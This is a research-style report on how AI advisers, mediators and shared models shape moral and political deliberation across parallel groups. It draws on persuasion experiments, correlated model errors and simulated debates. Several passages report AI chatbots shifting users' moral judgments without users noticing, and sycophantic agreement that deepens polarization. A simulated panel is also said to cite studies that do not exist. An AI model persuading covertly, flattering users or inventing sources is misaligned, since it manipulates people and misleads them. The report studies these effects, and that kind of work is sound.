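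With the system that raised missing views, most groups ended with a more moderate average opinion. With the system that sought common ground, two of the four groups moved further towards the side they already favoured, most noticeably one in which three of the four members had opposed the policy. This fits Sunstein's explanation that like-minded groups go to extremes because the arguments their members share mostly favour one side, an imbalance that a summary of the group's agreement does not correct.

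With only four groups and no discussions without AI for comparison, these results could easily be due to chance, and Xia and colleagues call them descriptive. They did not measure whether groups on opposite sides came closer together. If the pattern held in a larger experiment, opposing groups would probably converge, because each would hear the arguments that the other already had. By contrast, a system that helps the members of one group agree could move that group further from the others.

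### How far an adviser can move people

Questioners and teammates had little measurable effect on final opinions, but advisers that argue for a position have clearly changed them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). They told each model to persuade people of a chosen position. Participants rated their agreement on a percentage scale before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

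A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points relative to a control group, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. These models are now old, and persuasiveness rose with model size, so a current adviser may be more persuasive. But size was not the only influence. An earlier version of GPT-4o, probably the same size, moved opinion by only 8.6 points. If a provider updated its model halfway through a series of forums, later groups could have a noticeably more persuasive adviser than earlier ones.

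Advisers can also change the principles that people apply to moral questions. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two advisers from GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from overall consequences. 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the advisers and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

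In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act leads to the best outcome. In the other half, the harm is not worth it, so a person who follows rules and a person who weighs consequences should both reject the act. The method calculates separate scores for the two ways of judging:

utilitarian score = share rejected when the harm is not worth it − share rejected when it leads to the best outcome

deontological score = share rejected when the harm leads to the best outcome ÷ (1 − utilitarian score)

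If someone rejects nine of the ten acts that are not worth it and six of the ten that lead to the best outcome, their utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and their deontological score is 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86.

Users of the two advisers had nearly identical average scores at the start. Afterwards, users of the rule-based adviser had deontological scores 0.90 standard deviations higher on average, and users of the other adviser had utilitarian scores 0.98 higher. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. With a gap of 0.90, a randomly chosen user of the rule-based adviser would have a higher deontological score than a randomly chosen user of the other adviser about 74 per cent of the time. With the gap of 0.53 two weeks later, this would happen about 65 per cent of the time.

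Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, suggests that the adviser's influence can spread to other questions. People who had talked to the rule-based adviser had higher deontological scores than people who had no adviser, and higher scores were associated with less support for new policies on subjects such as abortion and mandatory vaccination. The adviser had never discussed these policies. The policy result is less secure than a direct comparison of randomly assigned groups, because it relies on a statistical estimate of how much of the effect came through people's moral principles.

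The adviser that argued from consequences raised participants' utilitarian scores but did not consistently change their policy views. Lyu and colleagues had expected this, because people who agree to judge a policy by its consequences can still disagree about what those consequences will be, as the Optimists and Preservationists did over the Bloomfield Track. Parallel groups could therefore adopt the same principle from an adviser and still reach opposite verdicts.

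Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had a chatbot argue against participants' own moral judgments. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone rated an act above 5, and for a stricter view if they rated it below 5.

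Among the 26 people who had given both low and high ratings and returned for the follow-up, the low ratings rose from an average of 3.2 to 4.4 and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Two weeks later, the averages were 4.7 and 7.0. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot did not change on average. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, so they may not have noticed that one was trying to persuade them.

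Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer again, as happened when the students rated moral cases twice without discussing them. The neutral conversations do not fully control for this, because their average combines high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but the sample is small and a larger experiment would be more convincing.

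### One stance for everyone or a different one for each user

None of these persuasion experiments had participants go on to deliberate in groups, so their effect on parallel groups has to be inferred. A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose two groups start with averages of 4 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and an adviser argues for a position of 8. If everyone moves a fifth of the way towards it, then:

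new opinion = old opinion + 0.2 × (8 − old opinion)

The groups end at 4.8 and 6.4, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.6. They converge because people who start further away move more. If the adviser instead moved everyone by one point, the groups would end at 5 and 7, still 2 apart. The average effects that Hackenburg and colleagues report are compatible with either pattern.

An adviser can also take a different position with each user. Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with its users or tell them what they seem to want to hear. If this makes people surer of the side they are already on, their opinions move away from the midpoint:

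new opinion = old opinion + 0.2 × (old opinion − 5)

The groups then end at 3.8 and 6.2, so the gap grows to 2.4. An adviser that argues against each user, like the chatbot in Hong Kong, narrows the gap.

| Adviser | Group from 4 | Group from 6 | Gap (from 2) | Measured in individuals | Inferred for groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for 8 and moves distant people more | 4.8 | 6.4 | 1.6 | Average movement towards the adviser's position | Convergence |
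| Argues for 8 and moves everyone equally | 5 | 7 | 2 | Average movement towards the adviser's position | Common shift |
| Agrees with each user | 3.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 | Not tested in the experiments above | Polarization between groups |
| Argues against each user | 4.2 | 5.8 | 1.6 | Movement towards the midpoint | Convergence |

Group discussion could strengthen or weaken these effects. In a mixed group, sycophantic advisers would push members further apart before the discussion, but these shifts would partly cancel out in the group's average. In a like-minded group, the advisers would push everyone in the same direction, and discussion would then tend to move them further that way. Sycophancy should therefore drive groups' conclusions furthest apart when each group is like-minded to begin with.

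Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization by giving some models information about the user, such as the user's initial opinion and reasons, while keeping the position that the model argued for the same. This made the models more persuasive by only 0.4 points on average. An adviser with one stance could therefore tailor its arguments to each participant and still push them all in the same direction, about as strongly as without tailoring. The result shows little about sycophantic advisers, which change their position to suit the user.

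Advisers with different stances could also separate groups that start with similar views. If individuals' scores have a variance of 1, the averages of random groups of five have a variance of about 0.2. Suppose half of the groups use a rule-based adviser and half use one that argues from consequences, and the two sets of users end up 0.90 apart on average, as they did in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues. If discussion doesn't shift each group's average, this difference adds about 0.2 (0.45 squared) to the variance between groups, doubling it. A researcher who didn't know which adviser each group had used would see fragmentation.

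### Help with reasoning but no verdict

If advisers can move people this far, agreement among groups with the same adviser may reflect little more than the adviser's influence. One response is to build tools that help people reason but leave the conclusion to them. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for such tools on questions like abortion, where each side may have a coherent set of values and there is often no principled middle ground. They argue that moving people towards the middle is a poor goal. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 on a scale may have reconsidered the question, become tired or deferred to the AI, and the score does not show which.

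Their alternative draws on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued for listening to opponents because they may be right, partly right, or wrong in a way that helps people understand their own view better. People can gain all these benefits without reaching agreement.

CONSIDER, their prototype, puts this into practice with several AI agents. One asks users for their view, their reasons and how strongly they hold it, then writes a summary for them to confirm or correct. Another uses the summary to construct an opposing position, which is fixed before the argument starts so that it doesn't shift towards the user's wording. A third argues for that position and tries to identify whether the disagreement is about facts or values. Records of where people disagree would also make parallel groups easier to compare, since new evidence might settle a dispute about facts but might not settle one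 about values.

Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, argues for a similar division of labour on different grounds. Facts about what people have written do not settle what anyone ought to do, so someone must still choose which moral principles a model trained on those writings should apply. Rivelli concludes that AI may suggest options but people must supply the justification and be accountable for it. In the proposed procedure, experts choose a principle and use a language model to draft proposals that follow it. A separate committee then debates the proposals without AI, records its reasons and any dissent, and must revise the decision if the results are not as expected.

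Rivelli can accept the objection that a good argument is good whoever or whatever produced it, because someone still has to judge whether it is good. A more serious problem is that a committee mostly chooses among the proposals in front of it. If a model drafted similar proposals for every committee, they could reach similar decisions even though each debated without AI and gave its own reasons.

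An AI system can still influence participants when it withholds a verdict. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies and found that providing facts and evidence was the most effective, at 27 per cent more persuasive than a bare instruction to persuade. Those models chose facts to support a position. A neutral questioner should not do that, but it still has to choose which considerations to raise. The Reflector, for example, asked a participant who opposed facial recognition to consider whether identifying suspects quickly might be worth the loss of privacy. If it raised the same point with everyone who opposed facial recognition, it could influence many groups in the same way.

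Hohnen-Ford and colleagues list further risks identified at a seminar where 16 experts tried CONSIDER. Users may accept the AI's summary of their values instead of thinking for themselves. The opposing views may come from a narrow range, because language models have moral and political biases. Both risks could make separate groups look more alike than their members are. Other risks could have the opposite effect, since people who feel attacked may hold their views more firmly, and some may treat the conversation as a contest to win. The researchers have not yet tested how often these problems occur.

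There is more evidence on AI that asks neutral questions. Before the discussion, people who had used the Reflector reported a better understanding of their opponents' reasons than people in the other two conditions did, but the advantage was small and no longer clear afterward. Some governments are already trying similar tools. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes a tool that Washington, D.C. used at a public session on AI in July 2025. It asks users Socratic questions but also shows them how other users' opinions are distributed, so they are not deliberating in parallel. To use it for parallel groups, an organizer would have to turn that display off until every group had finished.

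## Groups that share one model and groups that use different ones

When many groups rely on the same AI model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent groups.

### How many independent groups the agreement is worth

Suppose an organizer wants to know what a public would conclude after good deliberation, and each group's average differs from that conclusion by some error. As with the groups estimating a tower's height, part of the error is shared by all the groups and part is specific to each. Here the shared part comes from the AI model that all the groups use.

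Let r be the common part's share of the variance. Averaging n groups reduces only the groups' own parts, so if one group's error has a variance of 1:

variance of the average = r + (1 − r) / n

The average of m independent groups would have a variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent groups that would carry as much information:

effective number of groups = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

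With 40 groups and r = 0.3, the formula gives 40 / (1 + 39 × 0.3), or about 3.1, so the 40 groups count as about three independent ones. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, developed by Leslie Kish, to correct for interviewing people who resemble one another.

| Groups | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 13.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

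However many groups take part, the effective number can't exceed 1/r. At r = 0.3, going from 40 groups to 1,000 adds almost nothing.

The value of r depends on what the AI does. Software that only manages a queue of speakers should have an r close to 0, while a persuasive adviser could have a high one. In the earlier example with the two advisers built by Lyu and colleagues, the choice of adviser accounted for about half of the variance between groups of five. With r = 0.5, 40 groups that all used the same one of these advisers would count as about two independent groups.

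Larger groups have a higher r because they differ less by chance. In groups of 100, the same advisers would account for about 95 per cent of the variance. Each group would be more accurate than a group of five, but 40 such groups together would provide little more evidence than one.

An organizer can estimate part of r without knowing the right answer by randomly assigning groups to several models and comparing the average conclusions reached with each model. This comparison would miss any slant that all the models share, just as the bias test for the Habermas Machine could miss a slant that was the same in every group. How much an organizer gains from using several models therefore depends on how alike the models are.

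### Do models from different suppliers make the same mistakes?

Researchers can measure this directly when questions have accepted answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula the nine models count as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would be less than one. The effective number for human annotators was 5.8.

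Kohli's panel included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three 2026 models from different suppliers: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models had to pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three are equivalent to about 1.4 models with independent errors.

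Using models from different suppliers made little difference. Across the six leading models Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different suppliers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that models by the same developer shared more of their errors. The results may differ because suppliers' models have become more alike since then, or because the studies used different tasks. The 2025 study also found that accurate models shared more errors than inaccurate ones, which suggests that shared errors will persist as models improve.

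Models from different suppliers have a good deal in common. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping web text, similar architectures and training objectives, and similar fine-tuning methods.

These figures suggest what an organizer of 40 groups might gain by giving each of four models to ten groups. If r is 0.3 and the models' common parts have a correlation of c with one another, then:

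variance of the average = 0.3 × (1 + 3c) / 4 + 0.7 / 40

With unrelated models (c = 0), the 40 groups count as about 11 independent ones. With c at 0.42 or 0.56, they count as about five, only slightly more than the three they count as with a single model. Five is only a rough guide, because models' moral slants may be more or less correlated than their errors on these tasks.

Small models whose weights anyone can download offer more independence. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the small models' errors correlated at only 0.07 with those of the leading models, and adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only two-thirds of the time, and a majority vote of all 11 models was slightly less accurate than a majority vote of just GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a moral question, an organizer could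 not easily tell whether a small model's different advice corrected a shared mistake or added a new one.

A majority vote among models can do worse than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On average, 87 per cent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer.

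### The same ideas in different words

Advisers and mediators mostly produce open-ended text, such as arguments and draft statements. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from two different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. The researchers warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

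These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison, because any two responses to the same request share a topic and usually a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20 to 32 per cent of response pairs expressing clearly different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so models seem to repeat ideas, but less than the original figures suggest. People might repeat ideas too, but the original study did not measure how similar human responses to the same requests would be.

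Schaeffer and colleagues also counted how often each idea appeared. Of 750 responses from 15 models, 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. Most of the other comparisons, such as a glacier or a candle, appeared in less than 5 per cent of responses. If models supply moral considerations in the same pattern, nearly every group will hear the most common one, but only a few groups will hear each of the others. Organizers may be able to reduce this problem by changing the prompt, which Schaeffer and colleagues found reliably made responses more varied.

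### Moral judgments across models

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found that ten language models, five American and five Chinese, favored nearly the same values when choosing how to act in everyday dilemmas. The researchers took 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit and had language models write possible actions, each expressing one of ten values, such as security, tradition or benevolence. The ten models chose between the actions, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value. The correlation between these counts was 0.99 or 1.00 for every pair of models, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

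This does not mean that the models gave the same advice in 99 per cent of dilemmas. If one model chooses security in the first dilemma and benevolence in the second, and another does the reverse, their profiles are identical even though they disagreed both times. Chance also made the human profiles look more different from one another than they really were, because each person answered only about 110 questions, while most models answered 15,000.

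*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts case by case on 500 short moral scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another only slightly more often (91 per cent of the time) than human annotators did (88 per cent), but the models' reasons were much more alike than people's. When judging everyday wrongs, annotators and models chose from a list of ten principles, such as harm, honesty and respect. The overlap between two parties, measured as the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose, averaged 0.69 between models, 0.42 between people, and 0.35 between a person and a model.

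This similarity in reasons may matter more for parallel groups than the similarity in verdicts. Members who would otherwise have argued from different principles could all get the same few principles from their AI advisers, even if the groups used models from different suppliers. The groups' justifications would then be more alike than their conclusions.

Models do differ when a request forces a choice between two legitimate values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 such requests and scored each of 12 models' responses from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, Gemini on emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok on efficiency.

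These findings are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues, since models can have similar priorities on average and still disagree in hard cases. Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases, so we can infer little from their figures about how often models disagree in ordinary use. But forum organizers also tend to choose questions on which legitimate values conflict, so the choice of model may matter more in forums than in everyday advice. Models from the same supplier also disagreed in thousands of cases, so even updating to a newer version can change the advice that groups receive.

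More recent models show the same mixture of agreement and disagreement. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) asked ten models from nine suppliers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to choose between acts that involved care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. Acts involving sanctity ranked lowest on average for every model. Authority ranked highest for eight models and loyalty for the other two.

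### One model in different languages and wordings

Groups that share a model do not always receive the same advice. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) gave models dilemmas in English and Chinese and told them which language to reason in. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. Among the nine models tested most fully, switching the language changed up to 16 per cent of verdicts in the least affected model and up to 37 per cent in the most affected.

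On average, models judged people more leniently in Chinese, but the considerations that most influenced their judgments stayed much the same. The language of the reasoning had about twice as much effect as the language of the dilemma. In a forum with groups in several countries, using one model could therefore produce differences between countries that come from how it handles languages rather than from the participants.

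A model that uses a country's language does not necessarily represent that country's outlook. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared models' moral ratings in nine languages. Ratings of cases that depend on how a country's institutions work differed no more between languages than ratings of control cases that do not depend on institutions.

The experiment by Li and colleagues also found that most models were more lenient than human commenters, a slant that comparing the models with one another would not reveal. In a set of 847 dilemmas from Reddit, commenters had blamed the person telling the story 53.6 per cent of the time. Twelve of the 13 models did so less often, and the average was 39.6 per cent. Reddit commenters are not a moral authority and may be too harsh. But groups that asked any of these 12 models who was to blame would probably get more lenient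 advice than the commenters would give, even if they used several of the models.

The wording of a question can also affect a model's answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves several. When the question began "Should I", GPT-4o often refused to answer, which made it look less utilitarian than the others. When asked whether the act is morally permissible, all four models tended to give the utilitarian answer. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that rewording their instructions hardly affected models' choices, perhaps because their models always had to pick one of four actions. Participants in a forum type their own questions, so differences in wording could make a shared model's influence less uniform.

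### When communities use differently trained models

A religious community might choose an adviser trained on its own tradition, while a city government uses a general-purpose chatbot. If the two communities then reach different conclusions, the cause could be their values or their models. Suppose the groups' average support for a policy, from 0 to 10, would be as follows:

| | With model 1 | With model 2 |
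|---|---|---|
| Community A | 7 | 5 |
| Community B | 6 | 4 |

When both communities use the same model, they end 1 point apart, whichever model it is. If A uses model 1 and B uses model 2, they end 3 points apart and seem much more divided than they are. If they swap models, A ends at 5 and B at 6, so B appears more supportive. To separate the effect of the models from the difference between the communities, an organizer could randomly assign one of the two models to each group within each community.

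That works for a single event, but the effects of long-term use are harder to correct for. Lyu and colleagues found that their advisers' influence was still measurable after two weeks, and they suggest that even modest shifts could accumulate across a population. If so, communities would arrive at a forum with opinions their models had already influenced, and a questionnaire at the start would record these as the communities' own views.

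Whether this influence counts as an error depends partly on who chose the model. People who knowingly consult a model trained on their tradition are doing something like consulting a priest or a trusted newspaper, and they may want it to influence their views. The case is different if a supplier chose the model for them, or if they don't know that another model would have produced different arguments.

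### Models that deliberate with one another

Some researchers have had language models discuss moral questions with each other, without human participants. These experiments show how models respond to disagreement, which matters if AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Researchers can also run thousands of these groups in parallel cheaply.

*Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used 1,000 Reddit dilemmas on which commenters had disagreed most. The models in each pair separately decided who was to blame, read each other's explanations and could then change their verdicts. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 0.6 to 3.1 per cent of cases, depending on its partner, compared with 28 to 41 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

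Combining models therefore did not balance their views. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first but later reached consensus in about 290 cases. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict only six times in all, so all but at most six of those agreements must have been on its original verdict. GPT-4.1 conformed much more in a different format, where the models answered in turn. All three models date from early 2025, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for their successors.

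As models come to agree with each other, their preferences can also move further from people's. Todorov, Müller and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had five different models discuss 1,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must choose whom to hit. The models were unanimous in 36.4 per cent of cases before discussion and 94.7 per cent after it. The average gap between their preferences and those in a large international survey grew from 0.209 to 0.315, on a scale where 0 means identical preferences. Todorov and colleagues found that discussion replaced moderate preferences with simple rules, such as always saving humans over animals. The survey recorded what people chose without discussion, so it doesn't show whether human groups would have moved the same way.

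Even copies of one model can change their judgments by talking to each other. Keshmirian and colleagues had groups of two or three copies of a model discuss moral dilemmas for up to six rounds. All six models they tested became more willing to approve of directly harming one person to help others, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Their approval did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may not shift in the same way.

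Copies of one model have no differences in upbringing or interests to reconcile, so their shift toward utilitarian judgments must come from the discussion itself or from how models respond to being in a group. The resemblance to human groups seems superficial. An earlier study attributed people's utilitarian shift to more attention to consequences, whereas the models' shift came from less attention to moral norms or from more equal concern for strangers and friends.

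Newer models also tend to return to the answer they give when asked directly. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 on moral dilemmas and news issues. They gave each copy of a model some of the facts and a position to defend, so that the copies began by disagreeing. After three rounds on the moral dilemmas, the majority position matched the model's direct answer in 66 to 76 per cent of cases. If the majority position were unrelated to the direct answer, and the two possible answers were equally common, they would match about half the time.

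As the copies converged, they also dropped important facts from the discussion, losing between 22 and 72 per cent of them by the end, depending on the model and the setting. On the news issues, a group that mixed GPT, Gemini and Qwen kept 60 per cent of the important facts, while a group of different GPT versions kept 36 per cent. Mixing suppliers may help a discussion preserve information even if it does little to make the models' errors independent. None of these deliberation experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether those models lose as much information.

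### What simulated groups can show about people

A simulation can repeat a discussion with one thing changed, which is impossible with people who remember the first discussion. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) used simulated discussions to study how membership affects an ethics panel. Six AI characters, each with an assigned outlook, debated how to allocate scarce ventilators. A second panel kept four of the characters but replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a follower of Kant's rule-based ethics and a legal adviser.

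Both panels voted four to two for the same policy, which ranks patients by their chance of recovery and breaks ties with a lottery that slightly favours deprived areas and health workers. But the arguments changed, and three of the four remaining characters voted differently, according to the vote tallies in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*. The nurse, for instance, stopped supporting a policy of reassigning ventilators after the legal adviser described the risks of withdrawing them.

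These panels would look identical if compared only by the policies they chose, but their vote counts would show how easily a majority could have formed around a different policy. The researcher ran only one debate with each panel, though, and the same characters might have voted differently in a second run. Separating the effect of membership from chance would require many repetitions with each panel.

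The experiment shows how an organizer could use simulations to prepare a real forum. If a simulated legal adviser raises an objection that is missing from the briefing, the organizer can check it and add it. A sound objection is useful even if the simulation does not resemble human behaviour. Checking is essential because the characters sometimes cited studies that do not exist, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute. The characters also lacked the hierarchy and emotion of a real committee.

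Predicting whether human groups will converge is much harder. In Huang and colleagues' data, models' value profiles correlated at 0.99 with the average profile of the human participants, even though individual people varied widely. A simulation could therefore predict the average human response well and still greatly underestimate how much people differ. Wan and colleagues found that positions did vary much less in their models' discussions than in real discussions on social media. Giving each copy of a model a different character may not solve the problem, because discussion can pull the copies back towards the answer their shared model would have given anyway.

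Researchers could test whether simulated groups behave like real ones by using past deliberative polls that recorded each participant's opinions and small group. They would give simulated participants the same starting opinions and briefing, then compare the results with what the real groups did. The poll's results would have to be absent from the models' training data, or the models might reproduce them. If the simulations matched the average change in opinion, researchers could justify using them to predict a common shift. Using them to predict convergence or fragmentation would also require the simulated groups to end as far apart as the real ones did.

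## Starting points, order and chance

Groups drawn at random from the same public and given the same briefing and AI model can still reach different conclusions, because small early events may affect the rest of a discussion. For example, one group might happen to hear from an opponent first, or consider a vivid case before a dull one. A process is path dependent if its end point depends on such events or on where it started.

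Researchers can't detect path dependence from one group's discussion, so they run several isolated copies of the same process, assign people to the copies at random and compare the results. The best-known experiments of this kind are about music and party politics, so applying them to moral questions relies partly on analogy. Research on the order in which people consider moral dilemmas is more directly relevant, though most of it involves people judging alone.

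### Eight copies of one music chart

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly placed each visitor in one of eight "worlds" or in an independent group. Visitors to a world saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, while the independent group saw no download counts. The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group.

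They measured how much a song's success depended on the world:

unpredictability = average difference in the song's share of downloads, over all 28 pairs of worlds

This measures the spread between groups. In both experiments, the average for the 48 songs was higher than the difference between two random halves of the independent group. The average was higher still in the second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of scattering them over the screen.

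Salganik and colleagues found that the songs the independent group judged best rarely did badly and those it judged worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later cited "Lockdown" by 52metro, which came 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 people, in which Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity chart. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

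Visitors to the music site gave no reasons and had no stake in agreeing with anyone. People in a moral discussion give arguments, which might correct a bad start or give the early speakers more ways to influence the others.

### Which party takes which side

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) studied political opinions, which are closer to this report's subject, in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. They recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, 2,271 people for one experiment and 2,310 for another, and divided each sample among ten worlds. Participants said whether they agreed with statements on up to 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the worlds, but not the other two, they could see which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far.

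In the first experiment, the party more likely to agree differed between worlds on 13 of the 20 issues. When the eight worlds were compared in pairs, that party differed 49 per cent of the time, about as often as expected by chance. On a statement about student character, a Democratic majority agreed and a Republican majority disagreed in one world, while the reverse happened in four others. The parties were also more than twice as far apart in these worlds as in the two without information. Someone who saw only one world would probably have concluded that the issues touched on deep differences between the parties.

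Much depended on who answered first. The gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The gap in the worlds without information predicted the later gap less well, and the paper gives that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

The second experiment offered a $100 prize for predicting which party would be more likely to agree. Before giving their own opinion, participants chose a likely reason for their party's position and made a prediction. The first ten people now mattered less (a correlation of 0.42), and the worlds without information became the better predictor (0.69). Macy and colleagues think the extra tasks shifted attention from what others had said to the issue itself. A balanced briefing and a request for reasons might similarly make a deliberating group less dependent on its first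 speakers.

An early lead can also fade. Macy and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Arnout van de Rijt, who found that the worlds in the music experiment had been moving towards the results of the independent group. Macy and colleagues saw no such movement in their own experiment, which they had designed to prevent it. Visitors to the music site saw exact download counts, so each download of an unpopular song made it look a little better to the next visitor. Participants in the political experiments saw only which party was ahead, so a few dissenters could not change what later participants saw. If this explanation is right, an AI moderator that tells a group "most of you are in favour" could make an early lead last longer than one that reports a count of seven to five.

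Some of the 20 issues, such as obedience and group loyalty, had a moral side. But the researchers chose issues on which people had few settled opinions, and they accept that religious and ideological commitments inform views on matters like reproductive rights. Their results probably apply better to new moral questions, such as whether chatbots should be available for romance, than to abortion.

Pólya's urn, a simple model, shows how much early speakers can affect a discussion. Suppose a discussion opens with one argument for a policy and one against. Each speaker picks at random one of the arguments raised so far and adds another on the same side. After ten speakers, every split from 10–0 to 0–10 is equally likely, so there is an 18 per cent chance that all ten have spoken on the same side. If each speaker had chosen a side by tossing a coin, the chance would be 0.2 per cent.

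In the long run, the share of arguments in favour has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across copies of this discussion. If the discussion opens with ten arguments on each side, this falls to 11 points. People do not choose arguments at random, but the model suggests that a full briefing makes parallel groups more alike even if it changes nobody's mind, because the first few speakers add relatively little to what everyone has already heard. The Habermas Machine goes further by having members write their opinions privately, so nobody speaks first.

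### The order of moral cases

Order can matter even when no one else is involved. Three versions of the trolley problem help show this. In Switch, the familiar version, diverting the trolley kills one person and saves five. In Push, a bystander saves the five by pushing someone into the trolley's path. In Drop, the bystander instead pulls a lever that opens a trapdoor under that person.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, varied the order of such cases for professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, gives the percentage of people who rated Switch and Push as equally good or bad:

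| | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53 | 68 |
| Academics in other subjects | 55 | 71 |
| Philosophers | 54 | 73 |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50 | 75 |

Opinions about Push are fairly stable, but opinions about Switch are less so. People who have just condemned Push tend to judge Switch more harshly to match. The philosophers were at least as susceptible to this effect as anyone else, although they must have known the cases well.

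In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, the same researchers tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated Switch and either Push or Drop from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the order moved it from the good side of the midpoint to the bad side.

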